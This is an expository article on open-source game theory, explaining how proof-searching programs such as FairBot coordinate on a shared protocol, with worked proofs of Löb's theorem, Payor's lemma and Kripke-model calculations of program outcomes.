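# Programs that agree on a protocol by proving that the other will adopt it too

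## Two programs, two protocols and the problem of agreeing how to agree

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they act. One of its problems is how two programs whose authors may never have spoken can settle on the same protocol when more than one would work. For example, programs X and Y might have two protocols available, P and Q. If both adopt P, X gets 3 and Y gets 2, written (3,2). If both adopt Q, the payoffs are (2,3). Any other combination, such as X adopting P while Y adopts Q, leads to a fallback in which both get 0.

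Both programs do better under either protocol than under the fallback, but each prefers a different protocol. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this kind of game a bargaining problem. It has several equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each equilibrium is efficient, meaning no change helps one player without hurting the other, and the players rank the equilibria differently. Their example with these same payoffs is the old game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

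A rule for choosing between P and Q helps only if both programs follow the same rule. For example, X and Y could watch the same coin toss and adopt P on heads and Q on tails, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. Stastny and colleagues consider a shared fair coin the most reasonable way to play the symmetric game. But if Y's author settled on "Q on heads", or on taking the last protocol in alphabetical order, X and Y would need a further rule to choose between their two rules. They could differ on that rule too, and on any rule for choosing it.

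Lopsided payoffs make agreement harder, because each of the rival rules then has a principle behind it. Suppose the two possible agreements pay (4,1) and (2,2), as in another example from Stastny and colleagues. The first has the larger total, while the second gives the worse-off player more. A fair coin between them gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which have the largest product, as some theories of bargaining recommend. Two companies that train negotiating systems separately could each pick one of these principles in good faith and fail to reach a deal. The paper's framework allows "higher-order norms", which are norms for settling disagreements about norms, but the parties may differ over those too.

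Economists meet the same regress in meta-bargaining. Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995), in *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, proposed a procedure for reaching a compromise between two bargainers with conflicting notions of a just outcome. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* criticises properties of two other procedures, one by van Damme and one by Chun, and modifies both procedures. If one bargainer favours van Damme's procedure and the other favours Chun's, they still have a dispute, now about which procedure to use.

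The ability to read code does not by itself end the regress. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give an example in which two AI assistants must schedule a meeting. The payoffs are (3,1) for slot 1, (1,3) for slot 2, (1,1) for slot 3 and (0,0) for no meeting. Each side may submit "always my slot", expecting the other to yield, and then no meeting takes place. They propose a program that first works out what the two default programs would do and, if the result is inefficient, switches to something better, such as slot 3. It switches only if the other program's renegotiation routine returns the same improvement, so the programs have to agree on an improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that secures at least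 its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes (here 1 each), without prior agreement on a specific improvement. They prove that coordination can still fail above that floor.

### Games in which the players submit programs

In a program game, the players of an ordinary game, called the base game, each choose a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and returns an action, and these actions determine the payoffs as in the base game. Because every program must return an action, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only programs that halt against every opponent in the permitted set. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, guaranteed halting by using a language without loops.

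Tennenholtz also introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs (p₁, p₂) such that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Formally, U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p′, p₂) for every permitted p′, where U₁ is player 1's payoff, and likewise for player 2. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University why such games matter. Oesterheld's most direct answer was that they are a literal model of how AI systems from different developers could deal with each other if the developers disclosed the code.

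The original results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| **Player 1: D** | (3,0) | (1,1) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. If the players choose their actions directly, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer the (2,2) from mutual cooperation.

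McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard showed that a program can recognise itself by writing one in BASIC that printed "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. If both players submit the program that compares texts, each earns 2. A player who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Some program equilibrium yields any payoffs that the players can reach through their choice of strategies and that give each player at least as much as the others could hold that player to.

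That generality doesn't help X and Y, because the definition of program equilibrium gives them no way to choose among the equilibria. Two copies of "adopt P if the texts match, otherwise fall back" form a program equilibrium, and so do two copies of the same program with Q in place of P. Two programs that always fall back also form one, since neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

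Small differences also break the comparison. Critch points out that both programs will defect if one copy has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does, or if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python. Oesterheld mentioned an extra space, or a condition written the other way round. Howard had already noticed the problem with spaces. An exact-copy program therefore works for authors who have exchanged its text beforehand, but they could just as well have exchanged the letter P.

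Looser comparisons also have problems. A program's author can attach a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that somebody then has to do all the reasoning about whom to cooperate with before the program runs. Searching for a telltale phrase is worse, because an opponent can include the phrase and still defect. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which a number of programs searched their opponents for particular words, and as far as he remembered, the winner contained the words and defected. Comparing what the two programs do would make more sense, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

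### Running the other program

A program that runs its opponent to find out what it does may never finish. Suppose X runs Y on X's own code and adopts P if Y adopts P in that run. If Y follows the same rule, X runs Y, which runs X, and so on forever, so neither program returns an answer.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. In a chain of such programs, one eventually skips the simulation, after 20 levels on average if ε is 0.05, and the answers then pass back up the chain. The drawback is that, with this ε, the program cooperates 5% of the time even with an opponent that always defects.

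### Searching for a proof

A program can use proof search to learn what the other program does without running it. A short proof can establish facts about the result of a long computation. For example, we can prove that a program that ends by doubling a whole number returns an even number, without running the program. Since a proof is a finite text, a program can go through all texts up to some length, mechanically check whether each one is a valid proof, and then stop.

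cousin_it (2010), in *AI cooperation in practice*, put the idea to readers of the forum LessWrong as a puzzle. Program A searches all proofs up to an astronomical size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and returns 0 if the search fails. B does likewise, possibly with a different proof system and a different length limit. What do they return?

Later work mostly uses a simpler condition. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Some papers call the version that limits the length of the proof DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The counterpart for protocols is a program that proposes a protocol P, adopts it if the search finds a proof that the other program adopts P, and otherwise falls back. The code has to refer to itself, since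 the proof must concern what the other program does when it reads that code. This is not a problem, because a standard technique called quining gives a program access to its own text.

If the other program's only instruction is "adopt P", the proof that it will adopt P is very short, and a program proposing P finds it as soon as its length limit allows. If the other program will only ever adopt Q or fall back, no correct proof exists and both players get 0. A program with a single proposal therefore doesn't resolve a disagreement between P and Q. But it no longer depends on how the other program's code is written, because its condition concerns that program's behaviour. Proving things about behaviour can be hard, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for a large neural network.

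### What a proof system can prove about itself

A proof system consists of a formal language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual choice here is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the natural numbers with addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. PA can express statements about programs because programs and the records of their runs are strings of symbols, and any string can be coded as a number. "Y adopts P when given the code of X" then becomes a claim about numbers. Proofs are strings as well, so PA can also express claims about its own proofs.

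The notation keeps two things apart that are easy to run together, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains. PA ⊢ φ is a remark from outside the system: there is a PA proof of φ. The box, □φ, is a sentence of arithmetic, to the effect that some number codes a PA proof of φ, and it can appear in the middle of a PA proof like any other sentence. With a subscript, □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Write A for "X adopts P" and B for "Y adopts P". If both programs propose P and their searches have no length limit, their code amounts to

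A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

An unlimited search that fails never ends, so strictly speaking these are formulas, not programs that anyone could run. Barasz and colleagues work with formulas anyway, because proofs about real programs require carefully tracking proof lengths.

A proof system is sound if every statement it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods. FairBot relies on soundness because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the system is sound, no opponent ever defects against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

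In the box notation, ¬□⊥ expresses consistency, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind that includes PA can prove its own consistency.

This affects programs because the failure of a proof search is a fact about what the system cannot prove. The program DefectBot always defects, and PA easily proves that it does. If FairBot searches PA, with no length limit, for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, finding one would make PA contradictory. Anyone who trusts PA therefore knows that the search finds nothing and that FairBot defects. But proving inside PA that the search finds nothing would amount to proving PA consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. In the comments under cousin_it's puzzle, the discussion repeatedly shifted from what is true of the programs to what the programs can prove.

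Adding the missing statement as an axiom gets around this obstacle. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so PA+2 adds that as an axiom, and in general PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Each system proves everything the earlier ones prove, and more. If PA is sound, every added axiom is true, so all the systems are sound. A program can run different searches in different systems, and a search in PA+n has proof level n.

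None of this yet determines what FairBot does against another FairBot. Soundness rules out one cooperating alone, so either both cooperate or both defect. Either outcome is consistent with the code, since both programs cooperate if each finds a correct proof about the other and defect if both searches fail. Neither program waits for the other to act first, because the code only instructs it to look for a proof. For X and Y, when both propose P, the payoffs (3,2) and (0,0) both look compatible with the code, and which of them results depends on whether the proof exists.

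## How a circular condition is met: Löb's theorem

When X and Y both propose P, mutual adoption and mutual fallback both look compatible with their code. Most people guess that the programs fall back. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what a FairBot with a large search limit would do against a copy of itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof that Y adopts P would have to show that Y finds a proof that X adopts P, which would have to show that X finds a proof about Y, and so on, so no finite proof could contain the whole regress.

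The guess is wrong. A finite proof exists, and it avoids the regress by means of a sentence that refers to itself.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns any sentence φ of arithmetic:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The same holds for stronger systems that include PA. The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", and anyone who trusts PA believes this about every φ. But by the theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. If PA could prove it for every φ, PA would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

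The proof needs three facts about the box:

- If PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable. Checking a proof is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the checking of proofs again, now as a general statement inside PA.

It also needs a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs, supplies such a sentence for any φ, with PA ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each line of this table:

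| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → φ) | One half of the equivalence that defines Ψ |
| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)) | PA can check its proof of line 1 |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ) | Joining proofs |
| 4 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ) | Joining proofs again |
| 5 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | PA can check a proof of Ψ |
| 6 | □Ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □Ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | Ψ | Line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
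| 9 | □Ψ | PA can check its proof of line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The main step is line 6, which states that a proof of Ψ would give us a proof of φ. This holds for any φ, because the proof doesn't use the assumption until line 7. So when φ is "both programs cooperate", the first six lines use nothing about when the programs cooperate. Their code matters only because it makes them cooperate if there is a proof that they will.

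Critch and colleagues concede that the argument may be unsatisfying, because Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the programs. They conjectured that a more direct proof exists, in which the whole proof refers to itself: this is a proof of φ, so φ is provable, so by assumption φ is true. They illustrate the idea with two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. Each has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. The two then sign a document that predicts that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Members of each institution read it and conclude that the other will cooperate, and the prediction comes true although the document has no means of enforcement. Real institutions don't search for proofs in PA, so this is an analogy, but it shows that the cooperation results from the policies and the inspections that come before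 the document.

### The circle between two programs

Barasz and colleagues give a one-line proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. By inspection of the code, if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does, and Löb's theorem finishes the argument. They regard it as a "tidy logical accident" that the two programs in this case are the same, so they also give a proof for two separate implementations. With A for "X adopts P" and B for "Y adopts P", it runs as follows:

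1. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Therefore PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Since PA proves A ∧ B, it proves both A and B. X's search therefore finds a proof of B, and Y's search finds a proof of A. Both programs adopt P, and the payoffs are (3,2).

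Barasz and colleagues call this arrangement a Löbian circle. The derivation uses the texts of the two programs only in line 1, so X and Y can be in different programming languages. It also uses only half of each program's condition, that a proof leads to adoption, so it would still work if Y had other reasons to adopt P as well. With a limit on proof length, the result still holds if the limits are large enough, but the proof then needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of lengths.

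Nothing in the argument favours P over Q. If both programs proposed Q, the same five lines would give (2,3). Löb's theorem therefore shows that two programs with the same proposal will act on it, but not how their programmers come to choose the same proposal. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that programs modelled on FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game without showing how to resolve it.

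The result is credited to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft and allowed the proof to be reproduced. In 2010 he posted *AI cooperation in practice* under the name cousin_it. He wrote there that he had studied the subject for only four days and had a tentative proof, which was probably wrong or incomplete. Each of his programs returns 1 if and only if it finds a proof that both return the same value, or A ↔ □(A ↔ B). FairBot's condition is A ↔ □B. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a later forum post, observes that the two are equivalent. Suppose PA proves B. Then "A and B have the same value" is equivalent to A, so the condition becomes A ↔ □A, and A follows by Löb's theorem. In the other direction, if Slepnev's program returns 1, it has found a proof that the values are equal. PA can check that run, so it proves that the program returns 1, and hence that the other one does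 too.

One question in the post is whether every program of this general type that cooperates with itself and can't be exploited is equivalent to FairBot. According to a comment on the post, this is true for conditions without nested boxes but not in general. For example, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates also meets both requirements, but it behaves differently from FairBot against some opponents.

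### Why adoption wins over fallback

The same derivation doesn't work for mutual fallback. It would require PA to prove □(¬A ∧ ¬B) → (¬A ∧ ¬B), which it can't. Suppose that PA proves ¬A, that X will not adopt P. Y falls back if its search for a proof of A fails. The search does fail if PA is consistent, because a consistent system that proves ¬A cannot also prove A. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove from this assumption that the search fails.

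Barasz and colleagues write that "the positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes, because each program acts when it finds a proof and does nothing otherwise. PA can verify that a proof exists by checking it, but verifying that no proof exists would require assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that if both searches fail, both programs return 0 and so do return the same value. A program about to return 0 should therefore detect this and return 1 instead. One reply was that the program would then return 1 against every opponent. Another was that the argument confuses truth with provability, because the fact that both programs return 0 doesn't imply that either can prove they return the same value.

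The effect of the default becomes plain if we reverse it. Suppose X and Y adopt P unless they find a proof that the other will refuse. This sounds more generous than FairBot's rule. In symbols the conditions are A ↔ ¬□¬B and B ↔ ¬□¬A, which we can rewrite as

¬A ↔ □¬B and ¬B ↔ □¬A.

The same Löbian circle arises here, with refusal in place of adoption. PA proves ¬A ∧ ¬B, each program finds a proof that the other will refuse, and both get 0. Critch and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the Prisoner's Dilemma with limited search. Two programs that cooperate unless they prove that the other will defect both defect, once the search limit is large enough. Many of their readers had expected such programs to reach cooperation more easily than FairBots, because such a program never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to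 reveal its inner workings should first consider moving to FairBot's default.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a FairBot meets a program with the reversed default, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, but they could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it in 2026 for a particular proof system and checked the proof by computer. In their system the actions C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, and the axioms don't settle which is which. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns FairBot's code into the reversed program's code, so the two must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot must be the one that defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma FairBot then gets 3 and its opponent 0. In the game with protocols, one program adopts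 P by itself and both get 0.

### Conditions with exactly one solution

The results so far concern particular pairs of programs. A general theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the box, covers all of them. Take a condition of the form p ↔ F(p), where p occurs in F only inside boxes. A sentence that satisfies such a condition is a fixed point of it. The theorem states that the fixed point is unique in this sense:

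If PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(ψ) and PA ⊢ ψ′ ↔ F(ψ′), then PA ⊢ ψ ↔ ψ′.

A companion theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. For X and Y, we can substitute B ↔ □A into A ↔ □B, which gives A ↔ □□A. The simplest case is FairBot playing itself, where A ↔ □A. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* identifies this as a Henkin sentence, a sentence that asserts its own provability. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether such sentences are provable, and Löb proved his theorem to show that they are.

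This also explains what was wrong with the original puzzle. A sentence that is always true, such as 0 = 0, solves A ↔ □□A, because PA proves that sentence and can check that it does. A false sentence such as ⊥ would solve it only if PA proved ⊥ ↔ □□⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. But ¬□□⊥ implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. □A is a claim of arithmetic with its own truth value, which we cannot choose once PA has verified the code. Mutual fallback looked like a solution because we assumed we could set □A and □B to false together with A and B.

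Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to show that the outcome between two programs in this class depends only on their conditions. The program that compares texts falls outside the class because its action depends on the other program's wording.

### Computing outcomes height by height

Uniqueness lets us calculate what two programs will do without finding any proofs. We evaluate the conditions at heights 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ holds at a height if φ holds at all lower heights. No heights are lower than 0, so every boxed statement holds there, even □⊥. We then take the value at which the sequence settles.

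For two FairBots, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At height 0, □A and □B both hold, so A and B are true. At height 1, □B holds because B was true at height 0, so A is true. B is true by the same reasoning. Nothing changes at height 2 or later, so both programs adopt P.

The next table gives the values of A and B, in that order, for this pair and four others. T stands for true and F for false.

| X's condition | Y's condition | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Outcome |
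|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □B | B ↔ □A | T, T | T, T | T, T | T, T | Both adopt P |
| A ↔ □B | B ↔ ⊥ (never adopts P) | T, F | F, F | F, F | F, F | Both fall back |
| A ↔ ¬□¬B | B ↔ ¬□¬A | F, F | F, F | F, F | F, F | Both fall back |
| A ↔ □B | B ↔ ¬□¬A | T, F | F, T | F, T | F, T | Only Y adopts P |
| A ↔ □B | B ↔ ¬□A | T, F | F, F | F, T | F, T | Only Y adopts P |

The sequence always settles. A boxed statement requires something to hold at every lower height, so once it fails, it also fails at every greater height. Each boxed statement can therefore change at most once, from true to false, and a pair of conditions contains only finitely many of them. The table also makes uniqueness easier to believe, because the values below each height determine the values at that height.

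The heights come from Kripke models, which are collections of possible worlds with a rule for which worlds count when we evaluate a box in a given world. Height 0 stands for a world in which PA proves a contradiction. The statement □⊥ is false from height 1 upwards, □□⊥ is false from height 2 upwards, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these statements are false in reality, so we want the truth value that persists as the height grows.

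The lower heights also show which theories can prove a statement. PA proves a statement if it is true at every height, and PA+n proves it if it is true from height n upwards. In the second row of the table, X's fallback begins at height 1, which matches the earlier result that PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot and PA can't. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia article on such contests, reaches the same answer algebraically. It solves for FairBot's action and gets □⊥, which is false, although PA cannot refute it.

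The last row pairs a FairBot with a contrary program, which adopts P unless it finds a proof that the other adopts it. The Arbital article also works through this pair, and its formula for the contrary program's action simplifies to ¬□□⊥. The article mistakenly calls this formula false. It is false at heights 0 and 1 but true from height 2 onwards, so the contrary program does adopt P. The article correctly concludes that the FairBot refuses.

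### Why FairBot never adopts alone

In every row of the table where X is a FairBot, X adopts P only if Y does. As we saw, this holds against any opponent, even one written to deceive X, as long as PA is sound.

Mutual adoption followed from □B → A, meaning that X adopts P if there is a proof of B. Safety follows from the converse, A → □B, meaning that X adopts P only if there is such a proof. If X had a second ground for adopting P, it would still reach agreement with other FairBots, but it could also adopt P when the other program does not.

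X cannot in general prove that it is safe. Inferring B from "X has found a proof of B" within PA requires □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only when it proves B. People who trust PA can see that FairBot is never exploited, but FairBot can't use that fact as a premise in its own proof search.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent FairBot from refusing while the other program adopts. This happens against the reversed default, because PA may have no proof that the other program adopts even when it does. And in the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. In the game with protocols, the same behavior loses nothing, because if Y always adopts P, X can do no better than adopt P too.

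### Conditions on what is true

All of this depends on the boxes. Van der Hoek and colleagues study programs whose conditions refer directly to what the other player does, with no mention of proof. They call an outcome coherent if each player's condition justifies each action that the player takes, and they show that a pair of programs may have no coherent outcome, one or several.

Suppose each player's program is "I cooperate if and only if he does". Then A ↔ B and B ↔ A, so our original puzzle has two coherent outcomes here, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one player keeps that program and the other submits "I cooperate if and only if he defects", no outcome is coherent, because A ↔ B and B ↔ ¬A contradict each other. If each player's program is "I cooperate if and only if I cooperate", all four combinations of actions are coherent.

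Restoring the boxes removes both problems. Let X adopt P if it finds a proof that Y does, and let Y adopt P if it finds a proof that X doesn't, so that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □¬A. A and B are both true at height 0. At height 1, A is still true but B is false, and from height 2 onwards both are false, so both programs fall back. Y falls back even though X doesn't adopt P, because Y's condition requires a proof of that in PA, and there isn't one.

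Barasz and colleagues object that an approach with several fixed points, or none, doesn't correspond to an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already answered a similar worry by pointing out that ordinary games can also have several equilibria, or none if players may not randomise, and that nobody considers the idea of equilibrium inappropriate for that reason. Their definition identifies which outcomes a set of mutual conditions would justify, and they give a condition under which the coherent outcome is unique. But X and Y have to return an action when they run, and when two outcomes are justified, the rule "adopt P if the other program does" doesn't determine which one they should produce.

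## Programs that test for conditional trust

FairBot looks for a proof that the other program adopts P. In a 2023 forum post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch proposed a different test based on a lemma by James Payor. Each program adopts P if it finds a proof of □E → E, where E stands for "everyone adopts P". The formula means "if it is provable that everyone adopts P, then everyone does".

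Critch's follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), calls □E → E a statement of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. This isn't always true, because a verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. A program with the new test cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense. A comment on a later post compares this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others promise too. Signing one is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

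### Payor's lemma

The lemma concerns any sentence φ:

If PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem has the same conclusion but starts from □φ → φ. To prove the lemma, assume that PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ. Then PA proves each line below. The last column gives Critch's reading of each line, where φ means "everyone adopts P".

| Line | Statement | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ → (□φ → φ) | True for any φ | If everyone adopts P, the group is trustworthy |
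| 2 | □φ → □(□φ → φ) | PA can check line 1, and proofs can be joined | If everyone verifiably adopts P, the group is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □φ → φ | Line 2 and the assumption | The group is trustworthy |
| 4 | □(□φ → φ) | PA can check its proof of line 3 | The group is verifiably trustworthy |
| 5 | φ | Line 4 and the assumption | Everyone adopts P |

Payor's argument uses neither Löb's auxiliary sentence Ψ nor the third fact about the box, □φ → □□φ. Kumar points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many in which Löb's theorem fails.

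The self-reference is now in the programs. Each program's condition mentions E, which includes that program's own action, so the sentence we care about already has the circular form that Löb had to build into Ψ.

### Three programs with three proof systems

Critch's theorem covers groups, and he states it for three agents. Add a third program, Z, and write C for "Z adopts P", so that E is A ∧ B ∧ C. Each program may search its own extension of PA. Write □ˣφ for "X's system proves φ", likewise □ʸ and □ᶻ, and □ᴱφ for "all three systems prove φ". The programs satisfy these conditions:

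- □ˣ(□ᴱE → E) → A
- □ʸ(□ᴱE → E) → B
- □ᶻ(□ᴱE → E) → C

If all three systems prove □ᴱE → E, then all three programs adopt P. In symbols, this is □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E, which is the premise of Payor's lemma with E in place of φ, so PA proves E.

The lemma applies because □ᴱ obeys the two rules that the lemma's proof uses. All three extensions prove everything that PA proves, and if all three prove φ → ψ and φ, they all prove ψ. For example, if X searches PA, Y searches PA+1 and Z searches PA+2, the statements that all three systems prove are just the theorems of PA.

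Critch estimates that this route is roughly three times more efficient than one through Löb's theorem, because it takes about 6 lines of written logic, against about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. This measures how much a person has to read, not how long a program would search. With unlimited search, the length of the proof doesn't affect the outcome. When a commenter asked about limited search, Critch offered a version that he believed to be true but had not yet worked out precisely.

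The new test has a loophole. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a program that could prove that E has no proof would also prove □E → E and adopt P, even in a hopeless group. One commenter on Critch's post noticed this and wondered whether it was a feature or a bug. The problem can't arise if every program searches PA, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □E → E only if it proves E, and then everyone does adopt P.

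The loophole can arise when the proof systems differ. Suppose X searches PA+1, X's code treats Y as searching PA, and Y always falls back. As with FairBot and DefectBot, PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof of E. This gives X a proof of □ᴱE → E, so X adopts P alone. Critch describes the cooperation in his theorem as unexploitable, but this example shows that the description is true only if the proof systems are restricted. X loses nothing in the game with protocols, where it gets 0 either way, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would get 0 instead of 1.

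### Two worlds deep

For two programs there is a closely related test, in which X looks for a proof that Y will adopt P if X provably does:

A ↔ □(□A → B)

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* works out what happens when Y uses the corresponding test, B ↔ □(□B → A). The method is to suppose that X refuses and to look for a contradiction. Write ◊φ for ¬□¬φ, which says that PA cannot rule φ out. In a Kripke model, ◊φ holds in a world if φ holds in at least one world visible from it, and □φ holds if φ is true in all of them. X's condition then becomes

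¬A ↔ ◊(□A ∧ ¬B).

1. Suppose X refuses in world 0. Then world 0 has a visible world, world 1, in which □A is true and Y refuses.
2. Y's code is the same in world 1, because PA can verify it. Since Y refuses there, world 1 has a visible world, world 2, in which □B is true and X refuses.
3. But □A is true in world 1, so X adopts P in every world visible from world 1, including world 2. This is a contradiction.

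No model allows X to refuse, so PA proves that X adopts P, and the same argument works for Y.

The post's author thinks of world 1 as X's simulation of Y, and of world 2 as the simulation of X that Y runs inside world 1. The nesting stops there because world 1 already contains the assumption that X provably adopts P. For the original FairBots, the author had to add Löb's auxiliary sentence by hand and go four worlds deep. Two levels seemed right to the author, who compares them to a person imagining how someone else imagines them.

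### Fair players and betrayal

A 2026 restatement puts the formula ¬A ↔ ◊(□A ∧ ¬B) into ordinary language. Y betrays X if Y refuses to adopt P even though there is a proof that X adopts it. A fair player refuses if and only if it can't rule out that the other player will betray it.

A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose Y is fair and has a proof that X adopts P. To betray Y, X would have to refuse P, so Y can prove that X won't betray it. Y therefore adopts P and doesn't betray X. Now suppose that X is also fair and can prove from Y's code that Y is fair. Then X can prove that Y won't betray it, so X adopts P.

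The argument from Löb's theorem rules out mutual refusal but doesn't show how a player would reason its way to cooperating. The restatement's author had followed the argument but still felt that a mechanism was missing. With the new definition, the author could imagine being the player and reasoning, "The other player is fair, fair players don't betray, so I cooperate." The author concedes that proving the two definitions equivalent still takes Löb's theorem.

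Only one direction of the equivalence needs Löb's theorem. In the comments on Critch's post, Payor derived FairBot's condition, A ↔ □B, from his own. If X adopts P, it does so because □A → B has a proof. PA can check that proof, so A is provable. PA can also check the proof of A, so □A is provable too. The proofs of □A → B and □A together give a proof of B. Conversely, any proof of B is also a proof of □A → B. Deriving Payor's condition from FairBot's requires □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's theorem stated as a sentence inside PA.

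The new program therefore takes the same action as FairBot against every opponent when both have unlimited search in the same system. *Is there only one FairBot?* lists Payor's condition as another formula for FairBot, and a July 2026 follow-up to the Kripke-frame post, by the same author, is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

### Where to put the test

Payor described several other arrangements in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). In the simplest, only X uses the new test and Y is an ordinary FairBot. X has to prove □A → B, which is Y's rule, so X can prove it directly from Y's code. X then adopts P, Y finds a proof that X does, and Y adopts P too.

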